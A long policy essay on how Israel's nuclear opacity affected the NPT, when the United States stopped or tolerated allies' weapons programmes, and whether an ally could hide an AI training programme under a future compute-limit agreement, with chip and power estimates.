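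Syria's case suggests that Israel's arsenal was not a decisive reason even to keep chemical weapons. Syrian officials had long justified their chemical stockpile as a balance to Israel. But in 2013, though Israel's arsenal had not changed, Syria agreed to give up the stockpile after a sarin attack near Damascus led President Obama to threaten air strikes.

### Libya and Syria

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, pursued a bomb for most of the three decades after he took power in 1969. He depended first on Soviet technology and later on the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The programme was failing when Libya agreed in 2003 with the United States and Britain to dismantle it, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) attributes the failure of both Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein largely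 to weak state institutions.

By then Libyan leaders had come to see the programme as a liability and wanted better relations with Washington. Al Majalla, a Saudi-owned magazine, mentions an attempt to present the dismantling as a step towards a nuclear-free Middle East, which the United States and Israel strongly opposed. Libya still disarmed, even though Israel's arsenal may have been one reason it started the programme.

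Nobody outside Syria knows why it built its secret reactor. Israel is the obvious reason, but Syria has never admitted what the building was, and no records like Iraq's have appeared.

### Iran and Saudi Arabia

Iran denies wanting nuclear weapons, so it has never given an official reason for seeking them. It often argues that the world applies a double standard by punishing Iran while ignoring Israel, but that complaint is about the treaty's fairness and doesn't explain why Iran would want a weapon. Iran revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s, during a war in which Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted a secret weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, months after the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. That timing fits fear of Iraq and the United States better than fear of Israel's arsenal, which still existed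 when Iran halted the programme. Israeli and American bombing since 2025 has given Iran a newer and stronger motive, but it comes from Israel's use of conventional force.

Saudi Arabia has openly tied its nuclear choices to Iran. It cautiously accepted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and reserved the right to reconsider if Iran cheated, according to *JCPOA Collapse*, published by the Middle East Policy Council. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible", and he made the same point to Fox News in 2023. Israel has had nuclear weapons since before he was born, but he has made no such threat about them.

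In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, eight days after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar. Saudi officials said the agreement had taken years to prepare, and it is unclear whether it covers Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the Saudi and American governments announced that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement, and in 2026 members of Congress were still discussing how to limit the Saudi programme. By contrast, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009 in return for American nuclear cooperation. Both countries faced the same Israeli arsenal, so it cannot explain why they chose differently.

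| Country | Choice | Part played by Israel's arsenal | Part played by opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Stopped by 1973, ratified in 1981 | Began Egypt's interest in a bomb | Probably made ratification easier |
| Iraq | Sought a bomb from the 1970s | A major cause, alongside Iran and prestige | None visible |
| Libya | Gave up its programme in 2003 | Perhaps a cause at the start, not at the end | None visible |
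| Syria | Built a secret reactor | A plausible cause, without documents | Unknown |
| Iran | Weapons work until 2003, then enrichment | Secondary to Iraq and the United States | Keeps its double-standard argument weaker |
| Saudi Arabia | Keeps its options open | Small compared with Iran's programme | Little |

### The case for stability

The Israeli scholar Yair Evron is the main source for the argument that opacity protected the treaty, and the essay at E-International Relations sets out a version of it. Arab leaders knew about the arsenal, but without a test or an announcement they did not have to explain to their own people why they had no equivalent. Egyptian delegates have said privately at international conferences that an open Israeli posture would greatly increase pressure at home for an Egyptian bomb. The delegates had an interest in giving this warning because it helped Egypt press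 Israel, but the warning fits the wording of the 1981 letters.

South Asia offers some support for the argument that opacity reduces the pressure on rivals to respond. When India tested in May 1998, Pakistan's government came under intense domestic pressure and tested within three weeks. Pakistan already knew about India's capability, but after the tests it had to respond in public.

Cohen made a related argument in a 2008 study of Israel's nuclear policy. Unlike India and Pakistan, Israel has never publicly committed itself to keeping nuclear weapons and has never made an explicit nuclear threat. He also thinks Israel probably decided not to deploy battlefield nuclear weapons. In his view, Israel therefore never gave its bomb the legitimacy that other nuclear states have given theirs. He calls the regional consequences "more benign than had been feared", but he counts four hostile nuclear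 programmes, in Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and credits the failure of the first three to luck as well as policy. He writes that opacity probably moderated Israel's neighbours but did not stop them from seeking nuclear weapons.

Cohen also reports a common Israeli belief that the arsenal helped bring about peace with Egypt. Sadat's remarks during his 1977 visit to Jerusalem implied that the bomb had helped persuade Arabs to accept Israel's existence. If that belief is correct, the arsenal indirectly helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because peace made it easier for Egypt to join. But Sadat had many other reasons to seek peace, including recovering Sinai and gaining American aid.

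### The case for erosion

Critics reply that the treaty survived by leaving one country out of its rules. The United States opposes proliferation in general but has shielded Israel from scrutiny at the UN and the IAEA. Cohen thinks the 1969 understanding would have been much less successful without this protection, which also influenced how other Western governments treated the arsenal. Nobody has enforced the Security Council's 1981 demand for safeguards on Israel's sites or the treaty members' calls for Israel to join. Before the IAEA's general conference in September 2025, Egypt again linked the Middle East zone to the credibility of the non-proliferation system, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

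This grievance has clearly made agreement harder, as the disputes over the zone show. It is less clear whether it has made countries cheat or leave the treaty. Arab governments have threatened to leave if Israel declares its arsenal, but have stayed while it remains undeclared. Their own objections to proliferation have been selective. Cairo said little when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. After Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* wrote of the "synchronized silence of the Arab world", according to the Stimson Center. Members can resent a double standard and still prefer the treaty to a region in which several rivals have the bomb.

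Israel's arsenal is only one source of the resentment. In its 1981 statement, Egypt made two complaints that Israeli disarmament would not resolve. It said that the two superpowers had failed to end their arms race, and that the Security Council had not given countries without nuclear weapons a real guarantee against attack.

The harm at home is easier to attribute to opacity itself. Israelis cannot publicly debate in any detail how many weapons their country needs, what they cost or whether they work, as citizens of a declared nuclear state can. Cohen argues that the policy gives officials the convenience of working out of public sight, and in The Forward's *Should Israel Abandon Policy of Nuclear Ambiguity?* he warns that it leaves the programme outside the normal branches of government. Most Israelis accept this, and the journalist Ze'ev Schiff thought the policy deserved the Israel Security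 Prize, according to INSS. But the public's consent rests on what the government chooses to disclose. Domestic secrecy does not damage the treaty directly, but it makes Israeli voters unlikely to press for restraint.

### Would it be better to declare the arsenal?

The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued for an open deterrent in his 1982 book *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence*. He thought Israel could withdraw from most of the territory it captured in 1967 if it openly relied on nuclear weapons instead of the land for protection. He expected Arab leaders to be rational enough to be deterred, even if they eventually got nuclear weapons too. The policy would have been a gamble for the NPT. It might have led to a peace settlement that removed a reason to arm, but Feldman was willing to accept more nuclear states, which the treaty exists to prevent. Other Israelis, like Allon and Galili before them,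 doubted that so small a country could rely on mutual deterrence.

*The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy* (Maoz 2003) took nearly the opposite view. Maoz argued that Israel's conventional strength and its diplomacy after 1973 had prevented an all-out Arab attack. He thought the arsenal had achieved little, sped up the conventional arms race and started an unconventional one, and that secrecy had prevented Israelis from discussing whether the arsenal worked. He proposed giving it up as part of a regional zone free of nuclear weapons. Louis René Beres, replying in The Jewish Press (2004), accused him of ignoring Arab hostility and the record of Arab states and Iran of breaking their legal obligations.

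Maoz's doubts about deterrence have some merit. Saif (2014), an Egyptian political scientist, goes further, arguing that the arsenal has deterred nobody, since Arab states and armed groups have kept fighting Israel. But Israel never expected it to prevent every war. According to Cohen, Israeli strategists in the 1960s identified four situations that might justify nuclear use: an invasion of populated areas inside Israel's pre-1967 borders, the destruction of its air force, devastating air or chemical attacks on its cities, and a nuclear attack. When Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, they fought for land Israel had occupied in 1967 and did none of these things. That might show that the arsenal worked, or that the two countries never intended to go further. On unconventional arms, Maoz is right about Iraq's nuclear motive but overstates his case about the origins of chemical weapons.

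Cohen and Marvin Miller, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *Bringing Israel's Bomb Out of the Basement* (2010) that Israel acknowledge its arsenal without giving it up. According to the Middlebury Institute's *New York Times, Foreign Affairs Feature CNS Expert's Call for Israel*, they argued that silence had become counterproductive and cost Israel its "moral edge" in negotiations. They published a longer version of the article the same summer. The summary in its Arabic translation adds that silence groups Israel with states that defy the rules, even though Israel campaigns against proliferation. Cohen later suggested loosening censorship first and leaving official acknowledgement until last.

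If Israel acknowledged its arsenal, it could be included in arms control, since governments cannot negotiate limits on weapons that officially do not exist. But Foreign Policy Blogs' *Israel Nuclear Legitimation* (2010) objected that other governments would not recognise the arsenal just because Israel announced it. The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would still exclude Israel, and Arab governments would finally have to react. Cohen was proposing to give up a benefit he recognised, since, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Amimut* (2011), he has called opacity a "helpful fiction" for the treaty.

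More recent calls for disclosure have had little to do with arms control. In June 2026, an article from the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, recommended "selective nuclear disclosure" to deter Iran's missiles and possible chemical or biological attacks. That would extend Israel's nuclear threats to attacks by countries without nuclear weapons, which would probably hurt the treaty more than simply acknowledging the arsenal would.

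### What if Nixon had pressed Israel?

The United States chose to tolerate Israel's arsenal, so the fairest comparison is with what American pressure in 1969 might have produced. Cohen writes that Israel was then "unsure, even deeply divided" about its nuclear future and feared that Washington would make it sign the NPT. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to be optimistic about using the Phantom jets as leverage. But Cohen also writes that the programme's leaders found freezing their work unthinkable, and by then Israel had nuclear devices and a reprocessing plant.

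If the pressure had made Israel disarm under inspection, Egypt would have lost its main grievance, and the 1995 bargain would have been easier. Saddam would have lost only one of his reasons to want a bomb. He might have been more willing to start the conventional war he described, because he would not have feared a nuclear reply. There is no good reason to think India, Pakistan or North Korea would have acted differently, since each armed against its own enemies.

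Had Israel signed the treaty, it would perhaps have been more likely to hide its weapons program than to give it up, just as it had hidden the reprocessing plant from American visitors. One of the NPT's early members would then have been secretly committing a serious violation, and its later discovery could have damaged the treaty more than Israel's arsenal has from outside it.

Pressure on Israel might also have failed publicly. In September 1969 the treaty had not yet entered into force, and neither West Germany nor Japan had signed it. News of an Israeli bomb could have made them hesitate. But if Washington had withheld arms from a close friend, that might have persuaded them that the rules were serious. No evidence from the time shows which effect would have been stronger.

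Historians can separate the effects of Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from those of its opacity more easily than they can separate the effects of opacity from those of American tolerance. Saddam's recordings show him reacting to the weapons themselves, while Egypt's letters show its government making use of Israel's silence. Since 1969, however, that silence has always had American protection. Washington was still objecting during the two years between Israel's first devices and Nixon's meeting with Meir, but that period is too short to show how neighbours would have behaved if the objections had continued.

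India is a partial test of the claim that an open Israeli arsenal would have wrecked the treaty. No member left the NPT because of India's tests in 1998, and ten years later the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rules. A general collapse after an Israeli declaration therefore looks unlikely. The comparison is less useful for predicting Egypt's response, because Egypt, unlike Pakistan, had joined the treaty and would have had to decide whether to stay.

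## When do patrons stop an ally's weapons programme, and when do they let it pass?

The United States has made several allies give up nuclear weapons work. It forced South Korea to cancel a reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, shut down suspect work in Taiwan in the 1970s and again in 1988, and spent much of the 1960s steering West Germany away from the bomb. But it eventually overlooked the programmes of South Africa and Pakistan, much as it had Israel's. Broadly, the United States succeeded when it could threaten to stop defending an ally and applied serious pressure before that ally could make bomb material. It gave way when the ally already had the material, the United States wanted something else from the ally more urgently, and both governments could keep quiet about the programme.

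### South Korea

President Park Chung-hee lost confidence in American protection in 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how Park then started a secret weapons programme, Project 890. American officials began to uncover it in the autumn of 1974, when they learned that South Korea was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits the discovery to Richard Lawless, a CIA officer who half a century later co-wrote the Washington Post article calling for candour about Israel. The South Koreans called the plant a training facility, but American officials calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous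 running, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

Washington approached the other suppliers first. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and made NPT membership a condition, so South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975. France was willing to give up the reprocessing sale if somebody compensated the contractor, Saint-Gobain, which later accounts link to Dimona's underground plant. The United States also got South Korea to accept an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors.

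South Korean ministers still refused to cancel. They asked why Japan could buy a much larger French plant, and Ambassador Richard Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the border with North Korea. He warned that they were jeopardising an American loan for their next reactor, Kori II.

*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* gave Henry Kissinger, by now secretary of state, the option of dropping the effort to stop South Korea's plant and relying on the NPT and IAEA safeguards. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, State Department officials argued against this because the plant could weaken American domestic support for defending South Korea. In November two senior advisers told Kissinger they saw "an element of bluff" in South Korea's position, and on 2 December he chose stronger pressure.

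In *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), a cable of 19 December, the State Department told Ambassador Sneider to go directly to President Park if the South Korean government did not agree to cancel its reprocessing plant. Sneider was to ask whether South Korea would risk its common interests with the United States for the plant. If it cancelled, it could expect American help with civilian projects such as making reactor fuel. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, writes that American officials also threatened to withdraw troops. The cable is vaguer, but Park had already seen one American division leave South Korea.

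Cleary dates the cancellation to December 1975, which is slightly too early. According to a State Department telegram, the deputy prime minister told Sneider on 14 January 1976 that his government had come a "long way" but needed more talks. Park ended the negotiations with France that month, according to a 1978 CIA report summarised in Hayes and Moon's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (2011). The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow".

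That was an exaggeration, since Park did not suspend Project 890 until December 1976 and its missile work resumed nine months later. The CIA thought he gave way partly because the programme was going badly. Its warhead team of about 50 people quarrelled and made little progress. Hayes and Moon also credit American reassurance, especially the huge show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976. Still, by June 1978 the CIA found no evidence of weapons design or of any attempt to acquire reprocessing capability.

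### Taiwan

Taiwan took more persuading than South Korea. It had wanted a bomb since the 1960s to keep pace with China, Cheung writes in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In September 1976 its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised not to build reprocessing facilities, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016).

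Four months later, American and IAEA inspectors found what looked like a hidden exit from the fuel pond of Taiwan's research reactor, through which operators could have removed spent fuel unnoticed. Taiwan had also been in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) reports that the State Department demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor and change the direction of its research. The Taipei Times (2007) reports that by April 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had told President Carter that a heavy-water reactor project and a laboratory for handling radioactive material had closed. American officials confronted Taiwan again in 1978. They had strong leverage because Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and for fuel for its power stations.

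The work resumed in the 1980s. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taiwan had no specific plan to build a device but wanted the materials, skills and equipment to build one within a few months, before China or the United States could intervene. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer on the project, had been meeting the CIA since 1982. In January 1988 the agency brought him to the United States, the story reached the press, and Washington made Taiwan close a reactor and hand over its heavy water. Chiang, by then president, died that month, so his successor had to deal with the demand. Chang says in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* that the project had put American support at risk. Taiwan had good reason to fear losing it, because the United States had recognised the government in Beijing in 1979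 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan.

### West Germany

West Germany had no weapons programme like Israel's, so the United States was trying to keep it from starting one. West Germans depended on American troops to hold back the Soviet army, but Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that this protection alone may not have been enough to prevent a weapons programme, and that Washington may also have had to threaten to withdraw it. In 1963 President Kennedy threatened to pull all American troops out of Europe unless West Germany loosened its new security ties with France, which already had the bomb. American officials later hinted that their balance-of-payments problem might force a drastic cut in their role in Europe's defence. According to the journal *American Affairs*, the West German government understood the hint and acted on it.

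Many West German politicians hated the NPT. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called it a "new Versailles of cosmic dimensions". Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, writes that the decision to sign came only with the election of September 1969, which made Willy Brandt, the treaty's leading supporter, chancellor. West Germans voted two days after Nixon met Meir. Nixon had ordered his government not to press other countries, West Germany in particular, to sign, so American threats do not explain why it signed when it did, though they may have narrowed its choices earlier in the decade. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

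### South Africa and Pakistan

In August 1977 the Soviet Union alerted Washington to South Africa's test site in the Kalahari desert. Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test, but its prime minister, John Vorster, soon denied making the promise. The United States had already stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, and it later withheld fuel for a power station. But South Africa had its own uranium and enrichment plant, and by the end of the 1980s it had built six bombs. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted South African cooperation against Soviet-backed forces in the region. It knew that South Africa was enriching uranium at a plant closed to inspectors, but it eased some export controls and let American brokers help the country buy European fuel for the power station. It is less clear how much the administration knew about the finished bombs.

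The United States had tried to stop Pakistan in the 1970s. Cleary recounts that the Ford administration offered 100 attack aircraft in 1976 if Pakistan would give up a French reprocessing plant, but Kissinger refused to withhold all military aid. France eventually dropped the sale, and Pakistan turned to enriching uranium. Carter cut off aid over the enrichment in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration promised Pakistan $3.2 billion, and Congress let the president waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan. American intelligence followed the enrichment work throughout the decade, and in 1984 Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a limit it later broke. From 1985 a new law, the Pressler amendment, required the president to certify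 every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1989. By then "possess" was almost as loosely defined as Israel's "introduce", since Pakistan could have all the parts of a bomb and still qualify if it had not assembled them. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify Pakistan and aid stopped.

### Why the outcomes differed

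Gerzhoy argues that a patron can stop an ally's weapons programme when the ally depends on it for security and it threatens to abandon the ally. As Miller (2016) summarises the argument, an ally in danger will always be interested in a bomb because it can never fully trust its patron. The patron therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally builds one and promise to stay if it does not. This fits South Korea well and helps explain why Israel was harder to coerce. The United States had no troops in Israel and no treaty to defend it, so it could withhold arms but had no defence commitment to threaten to withdraw.

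But fear of abandonment also makes allies want the bomb. Park started his programme after the United States withdrew troops, and Kissinger's staff warned in 1975 that stopping the French plant would not remove his reasons for wanting a bomb. A patron also has to be willing to damage the alliance. In 1975 West Germany sold Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology over American objections. Cleary reports that President Ford and Kissinger would not raise the sale at top-level meetings with the Germans because they needed West Germany's help on too many other matters.

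The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. After Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments in 1976 and 1977, a government that relied on the United States could expect to lose aid if it pursued a bomb, so most such governments never started. Those that went ahead anyway tended to need America less or to underestimate the penalty, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. His argument is plausible but hard to test, because a government that never starts a programme seldom leaves a record of why. The waivers for Pakistan also showed other governments that they might escape the penalty if Washington needed them badly enough.

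The historian Francis Gavin argues that since 1945 the United States has consistently tried to inhibit the spread of nuclear weapons among friends as well as enemies, using guarantees, arms sales, treaties, sanctions and threats of force. Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, find support for this even in the apparent exceptions. They conclude that Washington tried to stop the Israeli, South African and Pakistani programmes and, when that failed, tried to prevent tests and other further steps. Kennedy's letters to Ben-Gurion and Carter's 1979 cut in aid to Pakistan fit that conclusion.

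But a constant aim cannot explain why American effort varied so much. Nixon did little for the NPT. Ford's officials took proliferation more seriously after India's 1974 test, but they were inconsistent. In May 1976, a few months after making South Korea give up its reprocessing plant, they offered the shah of Iran a draft agreement that could have let him reprocess American fuel if the United States chose not to buy it back.

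Or Rabinowitz sees Nixon's arrangement with Meir as the first of three Cold War deals on nuclear testing. The other two, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, were with Pakistan and South Africa. In each case Washington overlooked the programme as long as the ally did not test. A review of her book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, explains that a test by an American ally would have openly harmed American non-proliferation policy and could have embarrassed the president. Kissinger reasoned the same way in 1969. But some of the agreements were only implicit, as the Belfer Center's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* notes, which makes them hard to verify. Pakistan, for example, did not test in the 1980s, but it had reason to hold back even without a deal, because a test would have endangered its American aid.

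The Soviet Union may also have mattered more than these accounts suggest. In work discussed in a review published by the scholarly forum ISSF, Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded against proliferation, partly so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. Their argument is most convincing for West Germany, since keeping it from getting the bomb was one of Moscow's main aims in the NPT.

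### Comparing the cases

| Case | Stage at discovery | Dependence on the United States | Value to Washington | American domestic politics | Was silence possible? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Buying a reprocessing plant | Very high: troops, arms, loans | High | Congress tied reactor loans to cancellation | Hardly: NPT member with wary neighbours | Stopped |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 and 1988 | Research, then close to a capability | Very high: arms, reactor fuel | Falling as ties with China grew | Friends in Congress did not prevent pressure | Hardly: inspectors on site, China watching | Stopped twice |
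| West Germany, 1960s | An option, with no weapons programme | Very high: troops | Very high | Cost of troops in Europe unpopular | No: open debate, Soviet pressure | Joined the NPT |
| Israel, 1960–69 | Reactor under construction; devices by 1967 | High for aircraft, but no treaty or troops | Moderate and rising | A public fight would be costly | Yes: outside the NPT, no declared test | Tolerated |
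| South Africa, 1977–89 | Enrichment plant and test site | Low | Moderate | Opposition to apartheid favoured pressure | Yes: outside the NPT, no declared test | Pressed, then largely tolerated |
| Pakistan, 1980s | Plant on order in the 1970s; enriching by the 1980s | High, though China also helped | Very high until 1989 | Congress set limits but allowed waivers | Yes, with yearly certificates | Tolerated until 1990 |

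Neither an ally's dependence on the United States nor its value to Washington explains which programmes were stopped and which were tolerated. Israel needed American aircraft and Pakistan needed American aid, yet both kept their programmes. West Germany mattered more to Washington than any of the other allies and still came under pressure. American domestic politics encouraged pressure in some cases and discouraged it in others. Congress gave Ford more leverage over South Korea, while Nixon's advisers feared that confronting Israel would hurt him politically.

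Early discovery was not enough to stop a programme either. The United States found Dimona three years before the reactor started and learned of Pakistan's plans before the country could make any bomb material. South Korea's case differed because Washington used its strongest threats while the plant was still on order. South Korea could cancel a contract and call it a commercial decision, whereas Israel in 1969 would have had to dismantle weapons it had never admitted to having.

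The outcomes most closely match whether Washington could keep quiet about a weapons programme. The three tolerated countries were outside the NPT, so American officials could ignore their weapons work without excusing a breach of the treaty. China was watching Taiwan, and Chinese diplomats privately accused Washington of abetting Taiwan's nuclear ambitions, according to the National Security Archive. But silence may be partly a result of tolerance. The CIA knew a good deal about Taiwan's work in the 1980s, and Washington could perhaps have kept quiet about that too if it had wanted Taiwan to have a bomb.

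Pakistan offers the best evidence that a patron's other needs affect whether it tolerates an ally's weapons programme. The United States stopped aid to Pakistan in 1979, resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and stopped it again once the Soviet army had left. But the second cutoff may also have had another cause, since by 1990 Pakistan's programme was more advanced and harder to deny.

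The six cases all involve the United States during the Cold War. They are enough to show that no single condition decides the outcome, but not how much each condition matters, especially since several tended to occur together. They also leave out allies that never tried to get a bomb, perhaps because they expected Washington to stop them. The cases were not independent of each other either. Cleary writes that Park and his associates had studied Israel's example and hoped the United States would eventually accept a South Korean programme too.

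## Could an ally of a leading AI power run an undeclared AI programme with its consent?

No binding international agreement limits the development of AI, so no country yet has an AI programme that it must declare. If governments agreed on a limit, an ally of the United States could probably exceed it in secret, at least for a while, provided Washington was willing to ignore the breach. Most of the ally's chips would be American, and Americans would hold the best records of where they were.

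The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they arranged to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

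Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. These commitments are voluntary and do not limit what either country may build. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. A binding limit therefore seems unlikely soon.

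### What would "undeclared" mean?

A future limit on AI would need a countable measure, such as training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An agreement could require its members to declare every large data centre and every training run above a set number of FLOP.

An ally that had joined the agreement could break this rule by hiding a data centre, or by declaring the data centre and hiding what it was training there, much as Israel announced the reactor at Dimona and hid the reprocessing plant. An ally that had stayed out would break no rule, just as Israel breaks no NPT obligation because it never joined the treaty. Its programme would be undeclared only in the sense that neither the ally nor its patron would discuss it. The patron would presumably be a member, and whether its consent broke the agreement would depend on the wording.

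### Which allies have the computing power?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the clearest candidate. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, has since July 2026 allowed the UAE's government and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, to buy advanced American AI chips without a licence. It also allows this for American companies building data centres there, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. The Commerce Department justified the rule partly by the UAE's "key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the war with Iran. The UAE's access to chips thus rests partly on the kind of wartime help that once led Washington to overlook Pakistan's bomb programme, although the UAE has done nothing forbidden.

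That access is conditional. G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or Washington renews its approval. American export-control specialists don't know what becoming a US company would involve, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). It might mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake to an American owner.

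Saudi Arabia has a weaker position. In 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company, and the same number to G42. But Saudi Arabia still buys under a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 planned.

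America's closest allies need no special arrangement to buy advanced chips. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, but not for those going to Britain, France, Germany, Japan or South Korea. Some of these allies have their own AI developers, such as Mistral in France. Because they need no licence, Washington would have to change its rules before it could cut them off.

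On 19 November the United States added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list. The same rule made it harder for chip designers in some countries, including Israel, to get their advanced chips manufactured. The factory needs an American licence to hand over the chips unless the Israeli designer already has American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

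The November rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides companies from China and other restricted countries with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule does not limit what an ally may train for itself. Washington could therefore punish an ally for letting Chinese companies use its data centres and still ignore that ally's own AI programme.

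### Could a patron's own companies do the work?

French companies helped to build Dimona, but the programme and its plutonium belonged to Israel. An American AI company could do restricted work itself in an allied country. If a limit applied only to training on a member's own territory, the company could train a model in an ally outside the agreement and then send the model back to the United States.

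A trained model would be easy to move because it consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have around 300 billion weights, which would take up about 600 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary drive. The United States had planned to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it never enforced the plan and formally dropped it in November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

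American companies also get easier terms abroad than local companies do. In the five newly restricted countries, they can receive chips without a licence as long as monthly reports go to the government, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If G42 became an American company, it would be even harder to tell whether a secret programme in Abu Dhabi was Emirati or American.

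A patron whose companies trained models in an ally's data centres would have different incentives from Nixon's. He gained little directly from Israel's plutonium, which added nothing to the American arsenal, but this patron could have the models too. Its rival would then have good reason to count every allied data centre as the patron's, and might refuse an agreement that left allies out.

Governments are also discussing arrangements that would keep a host country from seeing what happens inside some data centres on its own soil. Estonia has stored copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter that data centre without Estonian permission. Gulf governments are interested in similar "digital embassies", according to EnterpriseAM, though none has one yet. They want them as backups in case of war. But a host that had signed an AI agreement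 could not let inspectors into such a site without permission from the government whose data it held.

### How large would a secret programme have to be?

A secret training run of 10^25 FLOP would take ten thousand chips about 29 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of an H100. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run would take 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds. European Union law presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, although the largest recent models have used far more.

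The site would need roughly 14 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its share of servers and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar estimate of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each.

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, developers could match a model's performance two years later with a ninth of the compute.

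| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same performance | 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 10,000 | About 1,100 |
| Power with the same chips | 14 megawatts | 1.6 megawatts |
| Power with newer chips | – | 0.6 megawatts |

The last row also assumes that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

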